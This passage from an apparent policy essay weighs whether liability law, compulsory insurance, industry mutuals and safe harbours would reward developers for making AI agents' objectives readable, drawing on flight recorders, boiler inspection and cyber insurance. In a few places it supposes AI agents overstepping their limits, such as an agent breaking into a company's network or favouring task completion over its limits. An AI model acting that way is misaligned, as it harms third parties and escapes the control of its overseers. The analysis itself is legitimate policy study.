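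Courts may also be harder on unfamiliar designs. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57% of the judges preferred the old one, explaining that people blame companies less for well-known hazards. This bias could hurt developers of inspectable agents if people are used to opaque ones. But the new drug was unattractive because its risk was uncertain, and a readable objective can reduce uncertainty about an agent's risk.

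### Flight recorders

After several airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board drafted the first American rule requiring flight recorders. Wartime shortages delayed the recorders' development, and the board postponed the rule three times before withdrawing it in 1944. It issued another in 1947 but withdrew it a year later because no suitable recorder existed. Recorders became mandatory on passenger aircraft only after a 1957 ruling. Three years later, two airliners collided over New York, and investigators recovered the heading, altitude and airspeed of the one that fell on Brooklyn from its flight recorder, as Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day, The Black Box Proved Its Worth* recounts.

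A few measurements of that kind show where an aircraft went but often not why. In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s suddenly rolled and crashed, and neither flight recorder had stored the rudder's position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not conclude until 1999 that the rudder in the second crash had probably moved opposite to the pilots' command. Investigators of an opaque hotel agent are in a similar position if they have a complete list of its orders but no record of what it was trying to achieve.

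The NTSB repeatedly asked for better flight recorders, and airlines objected to the cost. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1996 that the White House budget office had held up new requirements for months amid heavy industry opposition (*FAA to Require Updated Flight Recorders, but Delay Criticized*). Another set of upgrades spent more than seven years on the NTSB's list of most-wanted improvements before the FAA proposed them, at an expected cost to the industry of $256 million, according to FlightGlobal's *Agency finally moves after sustained pressure from NTSB*. In 2018 the NTSB asked for cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of sound instead of two. *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the NTSB cited nearly three dozen events in which two hours had not been enough. Congress ordered the longer recordings in 2024.

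Pilots instead objected that employers and regulators could use recordings of their conversations against them. The FAA's (1964) voice recorder rule neither required nor prohibited a feature that erased the whole recording. In a later rule, the agency promised some operators that it would not use voice recordings to fine them or act against their certificates. Federal law also generally requires lawyers to persuade a judge that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial before they can obtain an unreleased recording. This restriction doesn't cover the flight data, which either side in a lawsuit can use.

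Regulators and public investigators did more than liability or insurers to make aircraft easier to examine. It took them decades, even though flight recorders cost airlines only money and barely affect how aircraft fly. An AI developer asked to accept worse performance on every task to make its system inspectable would have a stronger reason to resist.

### Crash recorders in cars

Car makers installed recorders with much less prompting. In the 1990s General Motors and others made the computers that fire airbags record more data, such as speed and braking just before a crash. The data helped engineers understand how airbags performed. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set a common format for any recorder that a manufacturer chose to fit. In 2012 it proposed making recorders compulsory, but it dropped the idea in 2019 because nearly every new car already had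 one. The European Union made them compulsory for new models from 2022 and for all new cars from 2024.

Privacy groups raised the main objections in the United States because they worried about who would see the data. A 2015 federal law made the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve them.

Manufacturers had less to fear from these recorders than airlines or pilots did from theirs, because the data often count against the driver. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), an Illinois driver claimed that her airbag had gone off for no reason and caused her crash. General Motors used the recorder's data to argue that the crash had come first, and won. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeals court let prosecutors use data showing that a driver was travelling at 114 miles per hour before a collision that killed two teenagers.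 The data can also hurt the manufacturer, as in the Tesla case, where the car had detected the people it was about to hit.

Developers of AI agents are likely to act in the same way, building in records willingly when the records mostly show what the customer did and reluctantly when they expose the developer's own choices. A log of the hotel employee's instructions and approvals mostly shows what the customer did, while a scoring list shows more of the developer's choices unless the customer sets the weights. Pactum's negotiating software takes its goals from the customer's answers, so the developer of a product like that has more to gain from keeping the objective readable.

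### Boilers, wiring and reactors

Insurers have a better record than courts of making products easier to inspect, and boilers are the classic example. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing well over a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. It sold insurance with regular visits from its own inspectors, who could tell an owner what to repair. An explosion would cost the company far more than a visit, so it was worth spending a large part of the premium on inspection.

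Some boiler designs hid defects from inspectors, and only a change of design could fix that. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Engineers attributed it to a crack in a lap seam, where two plates overlap and hide the metal between them. Massachusetts responded with boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published a national code in 1915, which many states wrote into law. The code restricted lap seams to small boilers at low pressure. It also calls for openings through which people can clean and examine the inside.

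Inspection openings in boilers are probably the nearest precedent for a readable objective in an AI, because engineers changed the product so that outsiders could look for faults before an accident. Insurers supplied much of the knowledge behind the boiler code, but states made the code binding. The openings cost little and didn't make the boiler noticeably worse at producing steam.

Fire insurers did something similar for electrical goods, but with tests instead of openings. William Merrill, an engineer, came to Chicago to examine wiring at the 1893 World's Fair, and a year later he founded what became Underwriters Laboratories with money from insurers. The laboratory tests samples against a published standard, then checks the factory to make sure later units match. Its mark lets buyers rely on those tests without repeating them. The hotel's heaters lacked such a certificate. A heater that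 passes the tests earns the mark even if it is hard to see inside. AIUC's certification has the same limit because it also relies on tests.

In nuclear power, insurers also adjust the price. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover to reactors in the United States, multiplies each site's premium by an engineering rating factor based on the plant's past performance, so an operator can save money every year by running its plant well. But federal safety rules, not the rating factor, require designers to leave access to important components so that inspectors can examine them throughout the plant's life, and the insurer benefits from that access.

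### Drivers who accept monitoring

Car insurance is a modern test of whether customers will accept monitoring in return for a discount. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer that invited new customers to plug a monitoring device into their cars for a limited period. Drivers who did well paid less when they renewed. Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that volunteers became about 30% safer while the device was recording.

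The first finding supports the idea that careful developers could use inspectability as a signal. The second shows that observation can improve behaviour even before any discount arrives. But most drivers declined monitoring, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade the rest. Drivers could also unplug the device and keep the same car, whereas a developer can't cheaply switch back after a few months with an inspectable architecture.

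Jin and Vasserman also modeled what would happen if the insurer had to make its monitoring data public. Competitors could then offer good drivers the same discounts without paying to identify them. In the model, the insurer responds by monitoring fewer drivers, which leaves consumers worse off. An insurer that paid experts to study a purchasing agent's objective would have a similar reason to keep the results to itself.

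### Why cyber insurers did not reward good security

Cyber insurers mostly didn't reward safer designs, even though their market had many of the features that should have led them to, including expensive losses and customers who wanted cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain why in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up safeguards such as encryption. Since they couldn't measure a customer's risk well, they based most premiums on its revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

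Better assessments existed, but customers and brokers disliked them, and an insurer that insisted on one risked losing business to a competitor that didn't. Insurers also lacked data, because the law did not require companies to report most attacks. Their own claims files sometimes omitted which safeguards had been in place, because lawyers preferred not to record them. Attackers then changed their methods, and insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims.

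Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with much of AI, including agents that place unwanted orders for supplies. Driverless cars are an exception, they argue, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. For most other AI risks, they would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

An inspectable design would solve part of this problem, because the hotel agent's priorities are in one file, whereas a company's security depends on hundreds of settings and on the habits of its staff. But the design would not stop a competing insurer from offering the same cover without asking for the file. It also would not show how often a given set of priorities leads to an injury, which insurers can learn only from reported accidents.

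### When insurers can change a design

Legal scholars disagree about whether boilers or cyber insurance is more typical. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, because they have to estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and investigate claims. They give examples of insurers writing safety codes, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) with cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

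Trout tries to explain why both sides can find examples. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. Suppose a developer would keep expected harm at $4 million a year without insurance, but takes less care once insured, raising it to $6 million. Insurance has helped if the insurer's inspections and conditions then prevent $3 million of harm, leaving $3 million, but has made things worse if they prevent only $1 million, leaving $5 million.

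According to Trout, insurers can contribute least to safety where risks are small or where buyers already avoid bad products, and most where a catastrophe would harm third parties. This agrees with Polinsky and Shavell's finding that liability did little to make aircraft and cars safer. It also suggests that the hotel's heaters are a poor candidate for regulation by insurers, and that a model that can break into other companies' systems is a better one. But insurers also have to know which precautions to require, and they know far less about such a model than Hartford's inspectors knew about boilers.

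Hartford's inspectors could usually see the danger and knew how to repair it. Cyber insurers often had neither advantage. Even an insurer with both has to recover the cost of inspecting. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 examining the inspectable hotel agent and finds that it deserves the $210,000 premium from the earlier example. The insurer has to charge $230,000 to break even, but a competitor can see the offer, guess that the inspection went well, and charge $210,000. If insurers expect this, none of them will inspect. Fire insurers avoided the problem by jointly funding a laboratory whose mark everyone could see. The car insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study avoided it by keeping its data private.

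Insurers could follow the laboratory's example with purchasing agents by sharing the cost of checking that a safety limit actually governs an agent's orders, and by offering better terms to developers whose agents pass. This would reward a readable limit, but a developer can put such a limit around an opaque network. To reward a readable objective as well, insurers would need evidence that it prevents accidents the limit misses. Boiler engineers had similar evidence when they learned that cracks were forming where inspectors could not see them.

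## Proposals to make frontier AI developers carry insurance

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount the developer can pay. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, so liability gives the company at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. The fraction may be even lower, because much of a technology company's value is expected future profit, which the disaster could destroy.

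Suppose this company's opaque model has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster, and an inspectable version would have a 0.8% chance. The inspectable version would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, but the company would save only $20 million, because it can't lose more than the $10 billion it has.

Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. If the law required $50 billion of cover and the insurer knew the true risk of each version, the premium for the inspectable one would be $100 million a year lower. But if the insurer charged by model size, both versions would cost the same to insure. For a disaster that did $40 billion of harm, a policy priced by size would be worse than none, because the insurer would pay for everything and the company would lose its existing $20 million incentive to choose the safer design.

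A mandate to buy insurance therefore encourages inspectable designs only if the premium depends on the design. The proposals for frontier AI (the most capable models) differ widely on how to set that premium.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app in the *Garcia* case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs probably mattered more, since the company spent $56.1 million on computing power between January and August and was losing $8–9 million a month. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

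A Chapter 11 filing pauses most lawsuits against a company. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", which would generally let a buyer run the same models without paying for the harm they have already done. It named two winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, brand and AI models, and Disney bid $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

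It is still unclear what people with open injury claims will receive. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not address the lawsuits. Unsecured claimants usually share what remains after the company pays its bankruptcy lawyers, secured lenders and other creditors with priority. If $45 million remained to cover $100 million in injury claims and $50 million in other debt of equal priority, everyone would get 30 cents on the dollar.

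Liability insurance would help these claimants, because an insurer normally still has to pay after its customer goes bankrupt. Larger developers also have little cover compared with the harm they might cause. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million.

### Charging in advance for disasters

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed one of the first insurance mandates for advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would make developers strictly liable by treating the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, as Porcaro later argued. Developers would also have to carry private liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities.

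The required amount of coverage would not depend on inspectability, since a readable objective doesn't make a model less capable of hacking. Private insurers could still reward inspectability by charging lower premiums for models they understood.

Some disasters would cause losses beyond what any insurance policy covers, and the worst might leave no court to award damages. Weil would therefore make developers pay beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award punitive damages, which are added to compensation, only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when an accident shows that a developer risked something far worse.

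Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network and does $1 million of damage. The court concludes that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, or $100 million of expected harm. If no other accident of this kind will reach a court, the judge would have to add the whole $100 million to the award to make the developer pay for the risk it took.

With an opaque model, that probability would be mostly a guess. If one expert estimated 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. The developer of an inspectable agent might be able to show that the break-in came from a narrow mistake, such as a wrong entry in a list of authorised targets, and that the agent had no general tendency to ignore its limits. But if the file showed that the agent gave far more weight to finishing its task than to staying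 within its limits, it would support the larger award, so an inspectable design could greatly reduce or greatly increase the punitive damages.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to the idea:

- It has no precedent and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation.
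- It may be hard to find small accidents that indicate the risk of a disaster.
- Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the available information.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend money on better lawyers than on safety.

An inspectable design would ease the second and third problems, because a court could better judge from an accident how the agent was likely to behave in future. The fourth problem probably affects a developer's choice of design most, since few companies would accept a guaranteed loss of performance to avoid a penalty that no court has yet imposed.

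### The nuclear precedent

Several other proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The act divides the cost of a reactor accident into layers:

- **The first $500 million.** The operator of each nuclear site must carry this much private liability insurance.
- **The next $15 billion or so.** If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them, share the excess. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year.
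- **Anything beyond about $16 billion.** The operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065. The second layer is unusual because the operators pay for it only after an accident, and they all pay no matter whose plant had the accident. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to review each plant.

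Trout applied this model to AI in another 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developer would be strictly liable for any "critical AI occurrence", an event that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. This liability would also be exclusive, so nobody else would have to pay even if a customer had contributed to the accident. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require private insurance for it. Trout expects insurers to study what causes accidents, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules, as they did in nuclear power.

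Exclusive liability, under which only the developer can owe damages, would change which benefits of inspectability reach the developer. Without it, part of the saving from a safer design of the hotel's purchasing agent could go to the hotel, through fewer claims or a lower premium. Under exclusive liability, the developer would get the whole saving, up to the limit. But it could no longer use a record of edits to shift blame to a customer, so that record would lose its value in court.

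An AI insurer would also need to know what to inspect. American Nuclear Insurers can adjust a site's premium because it has decades of data on how well-run plants differ from badly run ones. Nobody has comparable data on whether models with readable objectives cause fewer catastrophes. Trout's proposal includes near misses, which would help because insurers could learn from events that did no great harm.

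### A government fee based on surveys

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the federal government insure risks too large for private insurers. The programme would be compulsory for developers whose models exceed a threshold of effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover their liability for a disaster.

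Trout wants the fee to reflect risk because the fee in the government's earlier nuclear programme reflected it poorly. That programme multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant.

For AI, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely each disaster was at each level of compute. If the experts thought that a model at a given level had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. The experts would include the developers, who know the most but also have a reason to understate the risk.

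A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would encourage honest answers. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts say the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but the group expected only 15% to say so, those 30% earn the bonus. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest earn the most by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Trout would fine developers heavily for agreeing on their answers in advance.

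Trout prefers a survey to government inspections because it should be cheaper and would let developers reveal how risky their models are without exposing technical secrets. Because the survey would keep those secrets hidden, the fee would mostly ignore inspectability. A developer would pay the same fee for an inspectable model as for an opaque one trained with the same compute. If the inspectable model needed 20% more compute to perform as well, its developer would pay a higher fee.

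The agency could fix this by asking the experts to estimate the risk of each design separately. If they put the risk at 1 in 10,000 for an opaque model and 1 in 12,500 for an inspectable one of the same size, the fees would be $100 million and $80 million. Someone would then have to check that a model sold as inspectable really acts on its readable objective, so the government could not avoid inspections entirely.

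The programme could also support inspectable designs through research. Trout would spend the fees on safety projects that developers had chosen to fund, with amounts set by a formula called quadratic financing, which makes a project's total funding the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers each give $1 million, the government adds $6 million to bring the total to $9 million, but it adds nothing if a single developer gives $3 million. Research into making objectives readable could therefore attract substantial government money if several developers contributed to it.

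### One insurer for a few developers

In the 2025 article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout recommends a narrow, deep mandate, which would require a few large developers to carry a great deal of private insurance that covers only catastrophic risks. Trout warns against a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate. A law requiring every AI company to buy a small amount of cover for ordinary accidents would mostly increase sales of existing policies, whose insurers have little reason to examine a customer's model.

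The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. If a developer could meet the requirement through its own captive, the premium would stay within the group, and no outsider would have money at stake or a reason to ask difficult questions.

Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would ideally cover all of these developers. This would solve the problem of insurers declining to inspect because competitors can copy their conclusions for free. A larger policy also makes inspection affordable. If the insurer provided $10 billion of cover and put the annual chance of a full claim at 1%, its expected loss alone would be $100 million a year, so it could easily spend the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate a deep, continuing audit would cost.

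Compulsory insurance is the private arrangement most likely to reward an inspectable design. The insurer would have the access and money to study a model closely, and it could lower the premium for an inspectable design or require a readable objective as a condition of coverage. Because developers would have to carry insurance, such a condition would have nearly the force of law. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require.

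But the insurer would use that power to require whatever reduced claims most cheaply. If better isolation of test environments prevented more break-ins per dollar than a readable objective, it would require isolation. It would need evidence to favour inspectability, and its own claims would provide almost none because there are only a few developers and disasters are very rare.

A single insurer could also overcharge. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, would have less reason to do so, because any profit would belong to the developers it insures. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose a mutual for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce common standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to manage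 frontier AI risk, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of investigations by experts.

Reviews by other members could make a readable objective more valuable. If five developers share a $5 billion loss equally, each pays $1 billion, so each has a strong reason to find out what objective another member's model was pursuing. With a readable objective, the member whose model caused the accident could hand over one file instead of giving its competitors access to its weights and training data.

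However, the members would be voting on their own premiums. If all five sold opaque models, a surcharge for opacity would raise everyone's costs, and they might never agree to one. A new company with an inspectable model would have to ask its larger competitors for a discount that none of them could get. The government could reduce this problem by appointing independent directors or by requiring the mutual to publish how it sets prices.

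Trout and colleagues note that the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, influenced design by giving owners a reason to build in brick. Members could see whether a house was brick, and everyone knew that brick was harder to burn than wood. An AI mutual would need an expert to check whether a model's readable objective controls its actions, and the safety benefit of such an objective is less certain than that of brick.

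Trout, Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest here too, because AIUC could benefit from a mandate. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) includes a note that the research was complete before Trout joined AIUC and that AIUC did not pay for it. The interest is a reason to be cautious about their optimism that insurers can learn to price catastrophic risk, since AIUC's business depends on insurers being able to do so. It matters less for the argument against captives, which doesn't depend on any forecast.

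### Federal backstops and catastrophe bonds

Other proposals divide the risk among several payers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining mandatory private insurance for frontier developers with an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, but phase it in once a national database has collected enough incidents to size it. It prefers the layered nuclear insurance model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government has shared insurers' terrorism losses since 2002. A July 2026 report led by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised the terrorism programme as a subsidy in practice. It sketched a scheme for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

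With five developers and a $20 billion pool, each developer would owe up to $4 billion after any member's disaster. If one of them switched to an inspectable design that lowered its yearly chance of causing a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it would save $8 million a year on its expected payments to the pool and, if its insurer recognised the improvement, $1 million on its private cover. The other four developers would together save $32 million. Most of the benefit of a safer design therefore goes to competitors, so each developer has little reason to adopt one alone, though it has good reason to demand one from the others. Developers don't pay for losses in the federal layer, so a safer design saves them nothing there.

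The law would also have to define which events count. CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties did not settle until 2024. For AI, CSIS suggests defining a category of model failure, a minimum total loss and an official who certifies the event. If the government had to decide whether a model had failed or had followed a customer's instructions, a readable objective could speed up the decision, although good logs would often be enough.

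CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI, which would give insurers better information. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that no party would lose money if a verification was wrong. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would want accurate ratings, and points to the crash tests that American car insurers fund. As with the Underwriters Laboratories mark, however, an opaque model could receive a good rating.

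Investors could supply some of the money too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe bonds among the instruments that may be needed for extreme AI risks, along with a developer mutual, special liability rules and government backstops. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and earn a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which pays for the damage. Because the money is already set aside, the payout doesn't depend on whether the insurer can afford it.

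Suppose a developer raises $500 million this way, and investors think there is a 2% chance each year that they will lose it all. They will want at least $10 million a year to cover that risk. If an inspectable design convinced them that the chance was 1.6%, the developer would save $2 million a year. But investors know only what the developer discloses, so they would probably rely on a published audit or a rating. They also care only about the event that triggers the bond's payout, such as a cyberattack above a certain size, and not about whether the model has other dangerous aims.

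When a payout depends on a specified event, a badly chosen event can leave victims waiting. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not pay out until April 2020, after COVID-19 had spread across the world, because the outbreak first had to meet a detailed set of conditions.

| Proposal | Who covers the loss | What sets the price | Likely effect on an inspectable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's mandate | Private insurers | The insurer's view of the risk; the required amount rises with capability | Rewards it if the insurer examines the design; punitive damages could help or hurt |
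| Trout's nuclear model | Private insurers | The insurer's study of what causes accidents | Rewards it up to the liability limit, given evidence that it prevents accidents |
| Trout's government indemnity | Federal government | Training compute and a survey of experts | Ignores it, or punishes it if it needs more compute |
| Trout's narrow, deep mandate | A specialised insurer or mutual | The risk of each developer | The most likely to reward it, through the premium or a condition of cover |
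| Dattani's mutual | The developers together | Members share the losses | Could reward it, but members with opaque models may resist |
| CSIS's backstop | Private insurers, then the industry, then the government | Varies by layer | Rewards it mainly in the first layer |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | The investors' view of a defined event | Rewards only what investors can verify |

### Whether anyone can price the risk

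Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism of cyber insurance applies to all the private proposals. Requiring developers to buy insurance doesn't give insurers the data to price it, so they might again charge by revenue, or by compute. A mandate could even be worse than liability alone, as in the example of the $40 billion disaster.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about whether AI is insurable will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. If it does, ordinary AI risks may not need an insurance mandate. But the cyber insurance market mostly failed to reward good security, so insurers could sell many AI policies without considering how a model stores its objective.

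Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to start estimating insured losses without claims data. The federal government already requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and Carpenter proposes requiring the same for severe AI disasters. These estimates would be most useful for gauging the size of a loss and how many policies it would affect. The probability of a loss is harder to estimate, but a readable objective could help. A regulator could therefore ask insurers to price the same disaster twice, once for an opaque model and once for an inspectable one. If the two prices were the same, developers would know not to expect a discount for an inspectable design.

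### Safe harbours

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, would reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits instead of requiring them to insure against it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a safe harbour (legal protection in return for meeting set conditions) from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

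The main attraction of Ball's plan is certainty, because a developer could read the standard of care before an accident. Experts could also update the standard as the technology changed. Under the tort system, a developer learns what reasonable care means only after an accident, from judges and juries who may know little about AI, and different courts may give different answers.

A safe harbour would reward inspectability only if the certifying body required it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims over misuse, and a readable objective would prevent $2 million of them. Without a safe harbour, making the objective readable saves the developer $2 million. With a safe harbour that doesn't require a readable objective, the developer pays nothing whether or not it has one. If the standard did require it, the developer would gain the full $10 million by complying. The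 certifiers' rules would then matter far more than what courts or insurers did. Certifiers that compete for developers' business would have a reason to keep those rules easy to meet.

The protection would cover misuse by customers, such as using a model to attack someone, but not accidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its own models. Liability for such accidents would remain, along with any incentive it creates to build inspectable designs.

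Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over AI that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developer publishes certain documents. One of these is a specification of how the model should behave. The developer of an opaque model could publish a specification without knowing whether the model followed it, so this requirement would do little to encourage inspectable designs.

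### Laws and bills

Lawmakers have required insurance for some uses of AI. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to have $5 million available through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The amount is the same however inspectable the car's software is.

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a law that would have gone much further, making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for other losses. The duty to insure would have fallen mainly on companies that use AI, such as the hotel chain, not on those that develop frontier models. Two years later the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive without compulsory insurance, which it has since withdrawn.

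Frontier developers have mostly faced duties to test and report. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also includes incident reporting, according to CSIS. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that a bill written by Anthropic would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. It would also let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. None of the provisions that Ghaffary describes would require insurance, but state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, and a less prominent one may well require it.

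China is encouraging insurers to sell AI cover rather than requiring developers to buy it. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of reserves to support it. CSIS describes the aim as faster adoption of AI, which gives insurers little reason to be strict about how their customers' models work.

The American reporting duties could still affect later insurance prices by giving insurers some of the incident data they lack. But regulators would have to ask developers which design each model used before insurers could tell from the reports whether inspectable models do better.

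## How large a performance penalty the savings could cover

An inspectable design pays for itself if it saves the developer at least as much in liability and insurance costs as it loses in revenue. Let R be the developer's yearly revenue, C its yearly liability and insurance costs with an opaque design, and s the fraction of those costs that an inspectable design would save. If the performance penalty takes a share p of revenue, the developer breaks even when

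pR = sC

The largest penalty it can bear is therefore

p = s × (C / R)

C consists of premiums, legal fees and the damages that insurance doesn't pay. It is an average over many years, so even a developer that has never had a serious accident has to include part of the cost of a possible one.

These three hypothetical developers would each save a fifth of their costs:

| Product | Yearly revenue | Liability and insurance costs | Saving | Largest bearable penalty |
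|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | $1 billion | $5 million (0.5% of revenue) | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Hotel purchasing agent | $100 million | $5 million (5%) | $1 million | 1% |
| Agent that sets drug doses in hospitals | $100 million | $25 million (25%) | $5 million | 5% |

The writing assistant and the purchasing agent save the same amount of money, but the writing assistant's company has ten times as much revenue to lose.

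The value of one fifth for s is a guess. It matches the earlier strict liability example, but that example also used invented numbers. s can be negative, as it was for the careless developer under negligence, but it can't exceed 100%. A developer that spends 0.5% of its revenue on liability and insurance therefore could not recover a 1% penalty through savings on those costs, even if inspectability prevented every claim.

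The formula also assumes that the developer loses a dollar of profit with every dollar of sales. If the developer saved 40 cents in computing costs on each lost dollar, the writing assistant could lose 0.17% of its sales before the inspectable design cost more than it saved. Large developers may not save that much. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that it must pay about 80% of this even if it needs less computing power.

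A small drop in performance can also cause a much larger drop in revenue. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases change which is best. A model that completes 2% fewer tasks could therefore lose far more than 2% of its sales. Its developer could cut prices to keep customers, but a saving of 0.1% of revenue pays for only a 0.1% price cut. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

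### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

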